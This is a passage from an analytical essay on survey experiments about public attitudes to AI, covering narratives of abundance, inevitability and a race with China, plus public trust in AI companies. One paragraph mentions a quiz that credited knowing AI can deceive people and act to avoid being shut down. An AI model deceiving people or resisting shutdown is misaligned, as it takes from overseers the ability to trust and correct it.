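*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing the abundance narrative. Its survey covered 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some read nothing, and the others read one of three statements about automation and AI by an invented politician. In the optimistic statement, the politician promised higher productivity, new jobs and policies to stay at the cutting edge. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted worse working conditions and fewer jobs, and promised to protect workers. A balanced statement combined the two.

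The researchers then asked participants whether politicians should intervene and offered them three real Change.org petitions matching the three statements. Among participants shown no statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 percent were willing to sign a petition.

| Change, in percentage points | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
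| Willing to sign any petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | No significant change |

The promise of abundance lowered the demand for intervention, mainly among people who had been pessimistic, but by less than half as much as the warning raised it. In general, the statements moved people away from their previous views, which reduced polarization.

Battiston and colleagues' conclusion that making AI a political issue reduces people's willingness to mobilize is too broad. The optimistic and balanced statements each reduced it by about 3 points, but the pessimistic one had no significant effect. A politician who warned about AI would have increased support for intervention but neither gained nor lost signatures. The researchers suggest this is why parties have been slow to take up the issue. Since then, AI has become prominent in American campaigns, mostly through data centers, which the statements did not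 cover.

The effects did not last. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the same people about two months later, they found no differences between the groups. Participants had read the statement only once, whereas people hear from AI executives every week, and repetition might have a more lasting effect. But the original conditions were also unusually favorable to persuasion because participants, unlike most readers of an executive's essay, had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue.

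Stated intentions were also a poor predictor of action. Around 43 percent of everyone surveyed said they would sign a petition, and about 3 percent did. The same caution should apply to every poll in which people say they would do something about AI.

### Expecting AI without accepting it

The Future of Life Institute's survey suggests that Americans largely accept the inevitability narrative's forecast that advanced AI will be built. Bryson Gillette found that 75 percent expected someone to develop AI that performs as well as human experts, while only 15 percent expected something to prevent it. For superhuman AI, the figures were 67 and 23 percent. About half expected expert-level AI to arrive with minimal safeguards.

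Most people surveyed by the Future of Life Institute wanted to slow AI down. Seventy-three percent supported slow, heavily regulated development, and 64 percent wanted an immediate pause until developers could prove that advanced AI was safe. Only 5 percent wanted it developed as quickly as possible. Many of these people must have both expected superhuman AI and wanted to delay it, just as someone can expect crime to continue and still want police. So when a company convinces the public that AI is coming, that doesn't by itself convince people to let the company build it without restrictions.

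People who scored high on a quiz about current AI were more likely to expect expert-level AI and more likely to object to developing it. Among high scorers, 86 percent expected it, and 71 percent thought nobody should develop it before proving it safe, or at all. Among low scorers, the figures were 59 and 45 percent. However, the quiz gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and can act to avoid being shut down. People who already believed this about AI scored higher, so some of the link between knowledge and worry comes from how the firm measured knowledge.

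The survey's sponsor favors strict limits on superhuman AI, and the description people read before the questions may have helped its case. They read that several named companies were trying to build these systems, which makes success sound more likely, and that critics warned of "extreme risks". The description was not one-sided, since they also read that proponents promised "enormous benefits". The regulation result is probably sound, because the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation got similar numbers after showing people arguments from both sides. The findings on inevitability come from a single survey, and nobody seems to have asked the same questions before the companies began describing AI as unstoppable.

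### The race with China, and who delivers the message

No published experiment seems to have shown people a company's argument about inevitability, or about a race with China, and compared their views with those of people who had not seen it. The nearest evidence comes from surveys that presented similar arguments to all respondents.

In the summer of 2025, the Program for Public Consultation presented 1,202 adults with arguments for and against regulating decision-making AI. Between 59 and 69 percent found the arguments against regulation convincing, including the argument that caution would hurt innovation. Even larger majorities found the arguments in favor convincing, and most people then supported regulation. The survey also asked about a treaty to ban weapons that fire without human control. At least 60 percent found the objections convincing, including the argument that enemies who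 built such weapons would gain the upper hand. Yet 74 percent wanted the treaty, down from 81 percent in 2024. Many people evidently found the race argument convincing but gave other arguments more weight.

The race also ranks low among the public's priorities. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 60 percent called competing with other countries a good reason to build expert-level AI, while 83 percent said so of curing diseases. The abundance narrative, especially its medical promises, is the part of the companies' case that appeals most to the public.

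In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) tested which trade-offs people would accept in AI regulation. In December 2025, they asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of invented regulations. The regulations varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether they were national or international. People chose the regulations that put safety first 12 percentage points more often, and Americans had one of the strongest preferences for safety. Chinese respondents leaned the same way, but not by enough to rule out chance.

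People in five of the seven countries preferred international rules to national ones, but Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. So support for international rules, which could slow the supposed race, was weakest in the two countries said to be racing. The race narrative could have caused this, or people in leading countries may simply tend to be less interested in such rules. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that respondents with high incomes, university educations and senior jobs cared less about safety relative to innovation than others did. Since most legislators come from this group, polls of the whole public may overstate how much legislators resist the race argument.

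Low public trust in AI companies might limit the effect of their messages. Only 27 percent of Americans in the Bentley-Gallup survey trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. In a 2025 survey of five countries by the Seismic Foundation, 42 percent thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33 percent thought they did. When the Future of Life Institute asked whom people trusted for guidance on AI safety, university researchers and international bodies ranked above company leaders, and one in five people trusted nobody.

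People may ignore a warning from a company they distrust, or take it more seriously because the company appears to be speaking against its own interest. They may also believe its warnings but not its reassurances. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation, which suggests that many people form their views on regulation without deciding whether the companies are honest.

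A fairly cheap experiment could test whether readers respond differently depending on who wrote a passage and what the writer stands to gain. Researchers would show readers one paragraph from "We Must Pace the Frontier", attributed at random to Amodei, a university professor or nobody, and ask how worried they were and what they wanted the government to do. A fourth group could see the same paragraph along with the value of Amodei's shares in Anthropic. Researchers could ask everyone the same questions again a month later.
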